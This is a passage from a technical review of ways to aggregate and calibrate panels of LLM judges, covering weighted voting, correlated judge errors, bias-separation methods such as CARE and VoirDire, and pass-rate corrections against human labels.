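| Chatbot Arena, 20 models | Xu and colleagues | .970 | .996 |
| SummEval, all items | *AGORA* | .543 | .557 |
| Topical-Chat, all items | *AGORA* | .685 | .700 |
| WMT22, all items | *AGORA* | .359 | .349 |

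Qian and colleagues used eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters. They report larger gains than the table shows because their main baseline averages the judges' probabilities, which gives .452 on SummEval and .546 on Topical-Chat. Most of the improvement over that baseline comes from fitting a single consistent ranking with equal votes. Judge weights add only .011 on SummEval and .014 on Topical-Chat. The significance tests also use the simple average as the baseline, so they don't show whether the weights alone make a reliable difference.

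In the third benchmark, NovelEval, judges assess how relevant a passage is to a query. Qian and colleagues kept only 7 of its 21 queries, dropping those on which the judges' averaged preferences had almost no correlation with human ratings. The result is weak evidence because a user without human labels couldn't make the same selection.

One judge in this panel was much better than most of the others, but Qian and colleagues' weighting did not take full advantage of it. On Topical-Chat, Gemma 2 9B alone reached .637 when they used only the direction of its preferences. The weighted panel of eight reached .599, or .602 when they used only directions for the panel too. A user with enough labels to identify Gemma as the best judge would have done better using it alone.

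Qian and colleagues also compared each judge's estimated discrimination with its consistency and accuracy. They assessed consistency by counting cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Across the eight judges on SummEval, discrimination had a correlation of .90 with freedom from cycles and .72 with accuracy. The estimate is therefore a better guide to consistency than to accuracy. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, since one that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

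They argue that this focus on consistency lets BT-sigma favour a consistent minority over a noisy majority. That can happen because confident, consistent preferences pull the fitted ranking towards them. But they acknowledge that the model can't detect a majority that is both consistent and biased. BT-sigma also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which many commercial models don't provide.

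Xu and colleagues' best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where ten LLM judges compared answers from 20 models. The weighted ranking was closer than the equal-vote ranking to the ranking from human votes, and it moved GPT-4 from third place to first. However, the equal-vote ranking was already very close, and the top two weighted scores were nearly equal, at 0.728 for GPT-4 and 0.725 for Claude v1, each with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9.

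Their other results are weaker evidence of accuracy. In a panel of six weaker and two stronger judges, weighting raised the rank correlation from .832 to .921, but both figures measure agreement with the weighted model's own ranking from the full dataset. The test shows that the weighted model can reproduce its own result from fewer judges, which it would do even if both rankings shared a bias.

Xu and colleagues also report that weighting made the Chatbot Arena confidence intervals 5.4% narrower. But the weighted scores are on a different scale and span about a third less from the best model to the worst, so the weighted intervals are wider relative to the gaps between models.

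Ahn found that weighting produced gains of .014 on the full SummEval data and .015 on the full Topical-Chat data, close to what Qian and colleagues reported. Weighting made the result worse on the full WMT22 data, where each judge made 25,000 comparisons among 19,725 translations, so each translation appeared in only two or three pairs. AGORA's pairwise version, which can also model ties, reached .363.

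### Weighted votes on fixed options

Verdicts such as "A" and "B" have no natural order, so a model built for scores doesn't suit them. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for such verdicts, Inverse Surprising Popularity, in *Beyond Majority Voting*. It first measures how often each pair of judges gives the same answer over many questions. For a new question, it predicts the votes each option would receive if the judges had answered differently, then picks the option whose actual votes exceed that prediction by the most.

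With two options in random order, this is equivalent to a weighted vote:

weight of a judge = 1 + average of (2 × rate of agreement − 1) over the other judges

Ai and colleagues give an example with two judges that are always right and two that guess. The good judges always agree with each other and agree with the guessers half the time, so each has a weight of 1 + (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1.33. The guessers have a weight of 1. Both guessers choose the wrong answer a quarter of the time. A plain vote is then tied and decided by a coin toss, so it is right 87.5% of the time overall. The weighted vote favours the right answer by 2.67 to 2 in those cases, so it is always right.

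If each judge agrees with the others at least as often as chance, the formula keeps the weights between 1 and 2, so one judge in a panel of four can't outvote the other three. With two options, the rule's only effect is to settle 2–2 ties.

Ai and colleagues also estimated each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges and used it in the log-odds rule for independent votes. They tested both approaches with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

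| Data | Plain vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.26 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.01 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.78 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

Both methods beat a plain vote on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Only UltraFeedback involves judging. The models choose the better of two answers, and the reference labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. MMLU consists of exam questions, and in the ARMMAN task the models predict which women will drop out of a phone-based maternal health programme. On MMLU, GPT-4o alone beat every way of combining the four models.

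The gains were larger with weaker models. Ai and colleagues tried 16 panels on each of three datasets, and Inverse Surprising Popularity beat the plain vote in 46 of the 48 cases. But adding weak judges still hurt the results, even with weighting. On UltraFeedback, adding four weaker models to the original four lowered the plain vote's score from 72.21% to 70.23% and the log-odds vote's score from 73.66% to 72.44%.

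The method does poorly on questions where several models make the same mistake. Ai and colleagues collected MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. A plain vote got 17.2% of them right, and the log-odds weights raised this only to 24.8%.

### Resisting outliers without learning weights

RoPoLL, which Acharya and colleagues developed and tested at Amazon Web Services, combines judges' scores without estimating reliability. It treats each judge's scores for an answer, such as 4 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, as a point in space. The combined score is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points.

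The geometric median calculation starts from the plain average of the judges' scores. It weights each judge by one divided by its distance from that point, takes the weighted average, and repeats from the new point until the result stops changing. A judge whose scores for one answer are far from the others' has little influence on that answer's result but can still have full influence on the next. With one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so scores of 8, 8 and 1 give 8, while the plain average is 5.7.

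Using all the criteria together helps when a faulty judge gives scores that are individually plausible. If the true scores on two criteria are both 2.5 out of 5, a judge that gives 0 and 5 stays within the permitted range on each but is far from the truth overall. In a panel of three, the geometric median can withstand one faulty judge but not two.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three open models on HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback, replacing some of the scores with artificial errors. The benefit depended on the kind of error:

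| Scores replaced | Result compared with the plain mean |
|---|---|
| None | Error up to 6.4% larger (median 0.9%) |
| 30%, with random extremes on each criterion | Error about 19% smaller (1.18 against 1.45) for one panel on HelpSteer 2 |
| Up to 50%, with zeros or reversed scores | Error within 0.3 points for one panel |
| Some, with accurate scores plus unbiased noise | Plain mean slightly better |

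They also report error reductions of more than 99% when faulty judges return numbers far outside the scale. A simple range check would catch those scores before averaging.

The geometric median therefore protects against judge failures, and its value depends on how often they occur. On HelpSteer 2, 0.6% of the judges' replies were unreadable, and the software recorded them as zeros. On HelpSteer 3, the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge. Users can detect such failures and ask the judge again, which removes much of the need for this protection. The test without artificial errors left these replies out, so it doesn't show how the two rules compare on natural failures.

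RoPoLL also can't distinguish a strict judge from a faulty one. A judge that scores every answer 2 points below the others always looks like an outlier and loses influence, even if it ranks the answers perfectly.

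## Errors that the judges share

Judges that make the same mistakes can be given more weight because they agree with one another. A panel is therefore less useful the more its judges' errors overlap.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli measured the overlap with nine judges from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences, such as "The hotel was full by noon" and "Every room was empty", and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 comparisons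 of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

On MNLI, the judges' error rates ranged from 28.2% for Qwen3 32B to 35.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Kohli recorded each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, then calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. The 36 correlations were between 0.161 and 0.603, with an average of 0.391.

The effective number of votes turns this average into a panel size. If *k* judges' errors are equally variable and every pair has the correlation *r*, then:

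variance of the average error = (variance of one error / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be the variance of one error divided by *n*. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's panel of nine judges provides 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four add only 0.22.

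The figures for the other datasets were similar, at 2.35 for SNLI, 2.48 for AlphaNLI and 1.99 for RewardBench. Rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the output more random hardly changed the figure. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different developers, and about 0.44 for both the OpenAI pair and the Meta pair. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93 because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

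The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the judges are. Adding a judge that guesses at random would raise it from 2.18 to about 2.6, because random errors don't correlate with the other judges', but the guesses would contain no information. A higher number is an improvement only if the judges are also accurate.

Shared errors make unanimous labels less reliable than they look. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

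Some of these errors reflect ambiguity in the items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, including 22 on which they split between the two wrong labels. Of the 51, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people gave the panel's answer. But the judges also tended to see contradictions where there were none. "Contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items, yet it was the panel's wrong answer on 26 of the 51. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

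Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points above the real panel. In the simulation, differences in difficulty between items explained only 7% to 14% of this gap. That estimate may be too low because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question can be easy for people but hard for language models.

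### The panel against its best member

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from each way of using the nine judges. Kohli fitted both kinds of weights to correct labels, while the majority vote and Dawid-Skene used none. The last column gives the results for simulated independent judges.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Weights by accuracy | Weights by error correlation | Best single judge | Independent judges |
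|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best single judge clearly beat the majority vote on three datasets and trailed it by only two items on MNLI. But finding the best judge requires correct labels, and the best judge differed between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench but scored 68.3% on MNLI, below the majority vote. A user who had no labels and relied on Claude for every dataset would have gained a lot of accuracy on some and lost accuracy on MNLI.

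Extra judges can also make a panel worse. On MNLI, dropping any one of six judges improved the majority vote. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, adding 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), although Gemini's own accuracy was about average. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, and a mistake shared by all three would get half the panel's votes.

Weighting by accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Each judge's weight was its accuracy, which on MNLI ranged only from 0.64 to 0.72. These weights are so close that four judges can never outvote five, so weighting does little except settle the 11 tied votes. Using the log-odds weights for independent votes wouldn't change much either, because the four best judges together would only just match the other five.

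Dawid-Skene lost 1.3 points on MNLI, probably because shared mistakes distorted its estimates of the judges' error rates. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, so a loss isn't inevitable.

Another approach uses the error correlations directly to give less weight to judges whose mistakes duplicate others'. Suppose judges A and B have an error correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with judge C. The weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are 29% each for A and B and 43% for C. On Kohli's data, weights of this kind gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI, even though Kohli fitted and tested them on separate items. Kohli attributes the instability to overfitting, meaning that the weights follow chance patterns in the fitting data. The rule also ignores accuracy, so a judge that guessed at random could receive the largest weight because its errors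 would be unlike any other judge's.

Kohli's results show that small adjustments to an equal vote achieve little, and that large ones need labels. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated independent judges, and Kohli concludes from this that no way of combining the verdicts can make up for correlated errors. The table doesn't support so broad a claim, because giving the best judge all the weight closes 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench.

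All four tests have a fixed set of answers, so the overlap in judges' errors may be larger or smaller when they score essays or long chatbot replies. The accuracy weights also could make little difference on MNLI because the judges were so similar.

### Repeated votes from one judge

A panel made of repeated calls to one model is the extreme case of shared error. Yang and colleagues measured the error correlation between repeated votes on LLMBar, the set of comparisons in which the worse answer often looks better. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By the formula for effective votes, five votes from a Qwen3 judge carry the information of about 1.0 independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge about 1.3.

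They also tested whether the correlation predicts how much a majority vote will improve accuracy. Their statistical model gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict. When the correlation is high, most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets an item right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. For a judge with 80% accuracy, three independent votes would raise accuracy to 89.6%. With a correlation of 0.7, three votes would raise it only to 80.5%.

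This model's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy on LLMBar, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points. An analyst can therefore estimate the correlation from a sample before paying for more votes. Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent.

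### Why agreement cannot identify a shared bias

When two judges' scores rise and fall together, both may be responding to quality, or both may be responding to length. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that an unlimited supply of scores may not settle which. Their theorem uses a simple model in which two independent, normally distributed factors determine each judge's score:

score = *u* × quality + *v* × nuisance

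The nuisance factor is something that should not affect the score, such as length, and *u* and *v* differ between judges. The proof replaces the two factors with mixtures of themselves, as if rotating the axes of a graph. The new factors are also independent and normally distributed, and they produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which set of factors contains the real quality.

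A panel of four judges shows what is at stake. Here are two possible descriptions of it, with quality and length measured in standard deviations:

| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0.5 × quality + 0.5 × length | 0.71 × quality |
| Judges 3 and 4 | 0.5 × quality − 0.5 × length | 0.71 × length |
| Best way to combine them | Average all four | Use only judges 1 and 2 |

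Under both descriptions, judges 1 and 2 agree perfectly, judges 3 and 4 agree perfectly, and the two pairs are uncorrelated. Every judge's scores vary by the same amount. If the first description is true, averaging all four judges cancels the effect of length, and the average tracks quality perfectly. If the second is true, judges 1 and 2 track quality, judges 3 and 4 track length, and the average has only a 0.71 correlation with quality. A third description swaps the roles of the two pairs.

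Polls can share an error that no comparison between them can reveal, and AI judges have a similar problem. Researchers have tried to address it by modelling the dependence between judges' votes, adding assumptions about how quality appears in the scores, and running experiments on the answers.

### Modelling the dependence between votes

Suppose judges A and B always vote alike and are right 70% of the time, while judge C is independent of them and right 80% of the time. A rule that assumes independence counts the votes of A and B as two pieces of evidence. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 2.33, so together they give odds of 5.4 to 1 and outvote C, whose odds are 4 to 1. The panel is then right 70% of the time. A rule that counted A and B as one vote would follow C and be right 80% of the time.

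*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* handles this with a model from physics, originally developed for magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. For a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to:

exp(sum of *h* for each judge voting "good" + sum of *W* for each pair voting "good" together)

Each *h* describes one judge's tendency to vote "good", which depends on whether the answer really is good. Each *W* describes a pair of judges, and a positive value means that the two vote "good" together more often than their individual tendencies would produce.

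In the simpler version, the pair terms are the same for good and bad answers, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The best way to combine the judges is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between them. In the fuller version, the pair terms depend on the true label, so agreement between two particular judges gives evidence beyond their individual votes. For example, if two judges are both fooled by fake citations, a "good" from both may be weaker evidence than their separate accuracies suggest.

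The paper proves that ignoring such patterns can reduce accuracy however large the panel is. In its most extreme case, every judge votes "good" half the time on good and bad answers alike, so no single vote is informative. But on good answers almost all the judges vote the same way, whether "good" or "bad", while on bad answers they split about evenly. A rule that assumes independence cannot use these votes to tell good answers from bad, but one based on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfectly accurate as the panel grows.

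In the paper's three-judge example, the correct rule would be right about 86% of the time over all patterns of votes, and the independence rule about 84%. The rules differ far more on one pattern, where the independence rule gives a 97% chance that the label is positive and the correct figure is 4%, but that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400.

The researchers used a version of expectation-maximisation to fit the models to unlabelled votes from six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

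| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same pair terms for both labels | Separate pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Is a summary factually correct? | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

The gains of 8 to 10 points over an equal vote are far larger than any Kohli found without labels, but they may depend on the tasks. The equal vote was right on only 60% of the summaries, about half of which were correct. That is surprisingly poor for such capable judges and leaves unusual room for improvement. The table also omits the best single judge, which beat most of the weighted votes in Kohli's tests.

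The fuller model needs more data because it has more free parameters. With six judges, it has 43, compared with 28 for the simpler version and 13 for the independence model. The estimates used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. Even with the extra pair terms, the model may not measure quality. It splits the items into the two hidden groups that best explain the votes, and if the judges respond more strongly to formatting than to correctness, those groups could be tidy answers and plain ones.

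### Separating quality from hidden factors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, represent shared biases as hidden factors alongside quality. Their method for numerical scores works in four steps:

1. Calculate which pairs of judges remain related once the scores of all the other judges are known.
2. Split these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model, and a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
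3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality and treat the rest as biases.
4. Weight each judge by how strongly it responds to the quality factor.

The second and third steps get around Shin and Sala's theorem by adding assumptions. CARE can separate the factors if they are independent, affect the judges in sufficiently different patterns and have different strengths. In the four-judge example, quality and length are equally strong, so CARE would not be able to separate them.

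Even when CARE can separate the factors, it needs a rule for deciding which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that quality should cause the strongest shared variation because it affects every judge, while a bias usually affects fewer judges or affects them less. This is plausible when the answers differ greatly in quality, but risky when they are about equally good, because formatting, which four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured, could then cause the strongest shared variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest a small set of human ratings as an alternative way to identify the quality factor.

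A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles right-or-wrong verdicts and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups, which it treats as independent once quality and the hidden bias are fixed, and analyses how the three groups' scores vary together. These three-way patterns contain information that pairwise correlations lack, and they allow the method to separate quality from the hidden bias if its assumptions hold. It still has to decide which of the recovered groups of items are the good ones.

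Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, had a smaller average error than four simpler methods on all six scoring datasets. On UltraFeedback, its error was 26.8% lower than that of a majority vote, which is the paper's headline figure, and 8% lower than that of the best simpler method.

On the other six datasets, CARE-Tensor beat every simpler method on five and narrowly lost on the sixth. CARE-SVD was much less reliable. On SHP, a set of preferences between answers, it was right 54.3% of the time, versus 62.6% for a majority vote and 69.5% for CARE-Tensor. Choosing the wrong version can therefore give worse results than ignoring shared bias. In *AGORA*'s separate tests with stronger judges, CARE never had the best result.

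The clearest demonstration of a shared error came from answers designed to fool judges. Each answer was only a stock phrase or a punctuation mark, so it was always wrong, and the judges also saw the correct answer. A majority of the panel still accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted it, but it still accepted a single colon 50% of the time, compared with 58% for the majority.

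### Changing the answers and measuring the response

VoirDire, by Shin and Sala, who also worked on CARE, uses experiments to supply information that scores alone lack. It changes the surface features of some answers but not their quality, for example by shortening the text, adding quotation marks in Markdown or swapping the positions of two answers. The same judges score both versions, and any consistent change in the scores shows how they respond to that feature.

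In the four-judge example, padding an answer would show which description is right. Under the first, padding raises the scores that judges 1 and 2 give and lowers those from judges 3 and 4 by the same amount, while under the second, only the scores from judges 3 and 4 change.

VoirDire uses these changes in two ways. It first shrinks the patterns in the original scores that resemble the judges' responses to the rewrites. It then chooses the judges' weights to make this ratio as large as possible:

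variation in the combined score across answers / (average squared change in the combined score after a rewrite + a penalty on large weights)

The ratio is higher when the weights distinguish between answers (the numerator) and lower when they let surface changes through (the denominator). Equal weights do well under the first description because the judges' responses cancel, while judges 3 and 4 lose their weight under the second. The method can therefore keep judges with opposite biases if those biases offset each other.

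Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models, using 32 rewritten answers for each type of change. The table shows some of the results. The figures for the first three datasets are average errors, so lower is better. The rest are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Plain average | Better CARE version | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (error) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
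| SummEval (error) | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| HelpSteer2 (error) | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 65.8 |
| MT-Bench | 61.3 | 59.4 | 62.4 |
| CivilComments | 71.5 | 74.7 | 73.9 |

VoirDire beat every other method on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where CARE-SVD was slightly better. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, VoirDire reduced error by an average of 7.4% on the scoring tasks and gained an average of 2.2 percentage points on the others.

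These panels had a lot of room for improvement, as their majority vote on Chatbot Arena was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Stronger judges may gain less, since Xu and colleagues found that the most capable judges they tested were much less sensitive to empty elaboration.

*VoirDire* also measured how far the combined score moved when someone added either emojis and formatting or a fake citation to an answer. On a ten-point scale, formatting moved the plain average by 0.51 points and VoirDire's score by 0.30, while a fake citation moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. *VoirDire* reports larger shifts for CARE, of 0.42 and 0.29. But Zhao and colleagues had reported only 0.38 and 0.23 for CARE, apparently on the same data, since the two papers' figures for the plain average and the majority vote are identical. By those figures, formatting moves VoirDire's score less than CARE's,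 and a fake citation moves both by the same amount.

The method depends on rewrites that leave quality unchanged. Automatic checks reject a rewrite if, for example, it changes a number or replaces too many words, but a shortened answer can pass them and still be less helpful. VoirDire would then penalise judges for detecting a real difference in quality, and more rewrites of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

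VoirDire also finds only the biases that its rewrites bring out. Some of the benefit carries over to related features. Calibrating on three other kinds of formatting change preserved 72% to 81% of the improvement on the original formatting test. But if every judge treats the same false claim as true, changing the layout of an answer won't reveal the error. The tendency of Kohli's judges to report contradictions that people don't see may be an error of this kind.

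The results also depend on human labels, although generating the rewrites and measuring the judges' responses does not require them. Shin and Sala set aside 10% or 15% of each dataset as labelled validation data. They used it to select two to six types of rewrite from up to 53 candidates and to set the strength of the two corrections. Accuracy depended heavily on these choices. On HelpSteer3, changing one setting to the next value they tried lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 49.5%. On RewardBench 2, removing one type of rewrite and retuning the method lowered it by 15 percentage points.

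They chose each dataset's settings by averaging over five random splits of the data, so an item used for testing in one split could influence the choice of settings through another split. This may make the results look slightly better than they would be on new data.

A plain average and a majority vote use no labels, so the comparison with them partly measures the value of having labels. The Yelp validation data had about 500 reviews. Sunkavalli got most of the benefit of correcting a judge's severity from only ten human-marked essays, so a simple correction fitted to 500 labels would be a serious competitor, but Shin and Sala's main comparison doesn't include one.

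## Calibrating judges against human labels

Human labels set the zero point of the scale and show how often each judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones, which the judges' own verdicts can't do. An analyst can use those two rates to turn the share of answers a judge passes into an estimate of the share that people would pass.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's passes include the good answers it rightly accepts and the bad ones it wrongly accepts:

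pass rate = share good × acceptance rate + (1 − share good) × (1 − rejection rate)

The acceptance rate is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the rejection rate is the share of bad answers that it fails. Solving for the share of good answers gives:

share good = (pass rate + rejection rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and estimates the two rates from answers that people and the judge have both graded.

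Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones. If it passes 76% of a model's answers, the estimated share of good answers is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 80%, so the raw pass rate was 4 points too low.

The denominator is the judge's separation, the gap between how often it passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. This judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a separation of 0.7. A second judge that passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones has a separation of 0.21. It would pass 91.8% of the same model's answers, and the formula again gives 80%. But dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the pass rate by almost five, compared with 1.4 for the first judge. The formula can't be used when the separation is zero.

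The two rates are also uncertain. If people label 200 of the model's answers and the judge grades another 10,000, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 points with the first judge and 8.9 with the second. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give 2.8 points. The correction is therefore useful mainly when human labels on some models' answers can help evaluate other models.

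### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse labels in this way. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 pieces, and found 92% of it valid.

Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, so no way of counting their votes could have caught it.

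Overall accuracy hides this weakness, because a judge that accepted everything would be right 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest acceptance rate, 83.8%. Its separation was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge with a 25% rejection rate and a 96% acceptance rate, but its accuracy would be lower, at about 82% compared with 91%.

A judge that separates valid from invalid feedback poorly also shrinks the differences between models. The share of valid feedback was 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus and 86.5% for GPT-4. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects only 25% of invalid feedback would pass 95.0% and 93.2%, reducing the gap from about 9 points to about 2.

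Jain and colleagues compared several ways to estimate each model's share of valid feedback:

| Method | Reported maximum error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Regression without labels | 15.8 |
| Majority vote | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges | 2.8 |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 |

The figures for the two votes come from repaired data. Before the repair, almost 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8 points. Matching misformatted replies to the right feedback cut the share of missing or unreadable verdicts to 3.5% and the maximum error to 4.8 points.

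The veto marks feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, which suits judges that accept too much feedback. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also depended much less on the repair, with a maximum error of 4.4 points on the original data.

The regression applies the pass-rate equation to every combination of model and judge at once. It uses 196 pass rates to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates. The fitted values have to reproduce the pass rates while staying close to what the labels show.

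Without human labels, the regression does badly because the pass rates alone don't determine the zero point. Labels for one model were enough for the regression to match the best vote.

The table overstates the regression's advantage because it compares the regression's average error with the worst error of each of the two votes across all six models. Training on five labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the regression's 1.2 is the average of six errors, one for each choice of test model. A better baseline would use the same labels, about 5,000 of them, and no judges. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five would be off by 2.3 points on average, about twice the regression's error.

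Jain and colleagues also used the labels to tune both of the better methods. They chose the four-vote threshold on the same six models they tested it on, and they searched for the best weights for the terms in the regression. The evidence covers one task, and five of the six models had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%.

The regression also assumes constancy, meaning that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. This is doubtful here because the models judged their own feedback and one another's.

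### When error rates differ between models

Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the rates differ in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Mistral's separation was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

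| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with the same rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the raw pass rates put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The formula explains why. When both models share the same rates, everything cancels from the difference between their estimates except the separation:

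corrected difference = raw difference / separation

Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's separation of 0.38 gives about −33. As long as the separation is positive, this correction can only widen the gap between two models, not change which one comes out ahead. Correcting each model with its own rates can change the order, but Gemma's separation was so small here that the interval included almost any result.

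Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's separation for each model before sharing rates between them, but this check doesn't always prevent errors. In mathematics, the difference between the two separations could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate and letting those rates vary across groups of answers.

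### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. It starts with the judge's average over many answers and corrects it using a small random sample of the same model's answers that people have labelled:

estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled answers

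Suppose a judge passes 92% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 91% and people pass 80%. Subtracting this 11-point gap from 92% gives an estimated human pass rate of 81% for the unlabelled answers. The gap includes the effects of the judge's severity, its response to length and any preference for the model's family, so the analyst doesn't have to identify the cause. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is.

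A later version, PPI++, controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human average on labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

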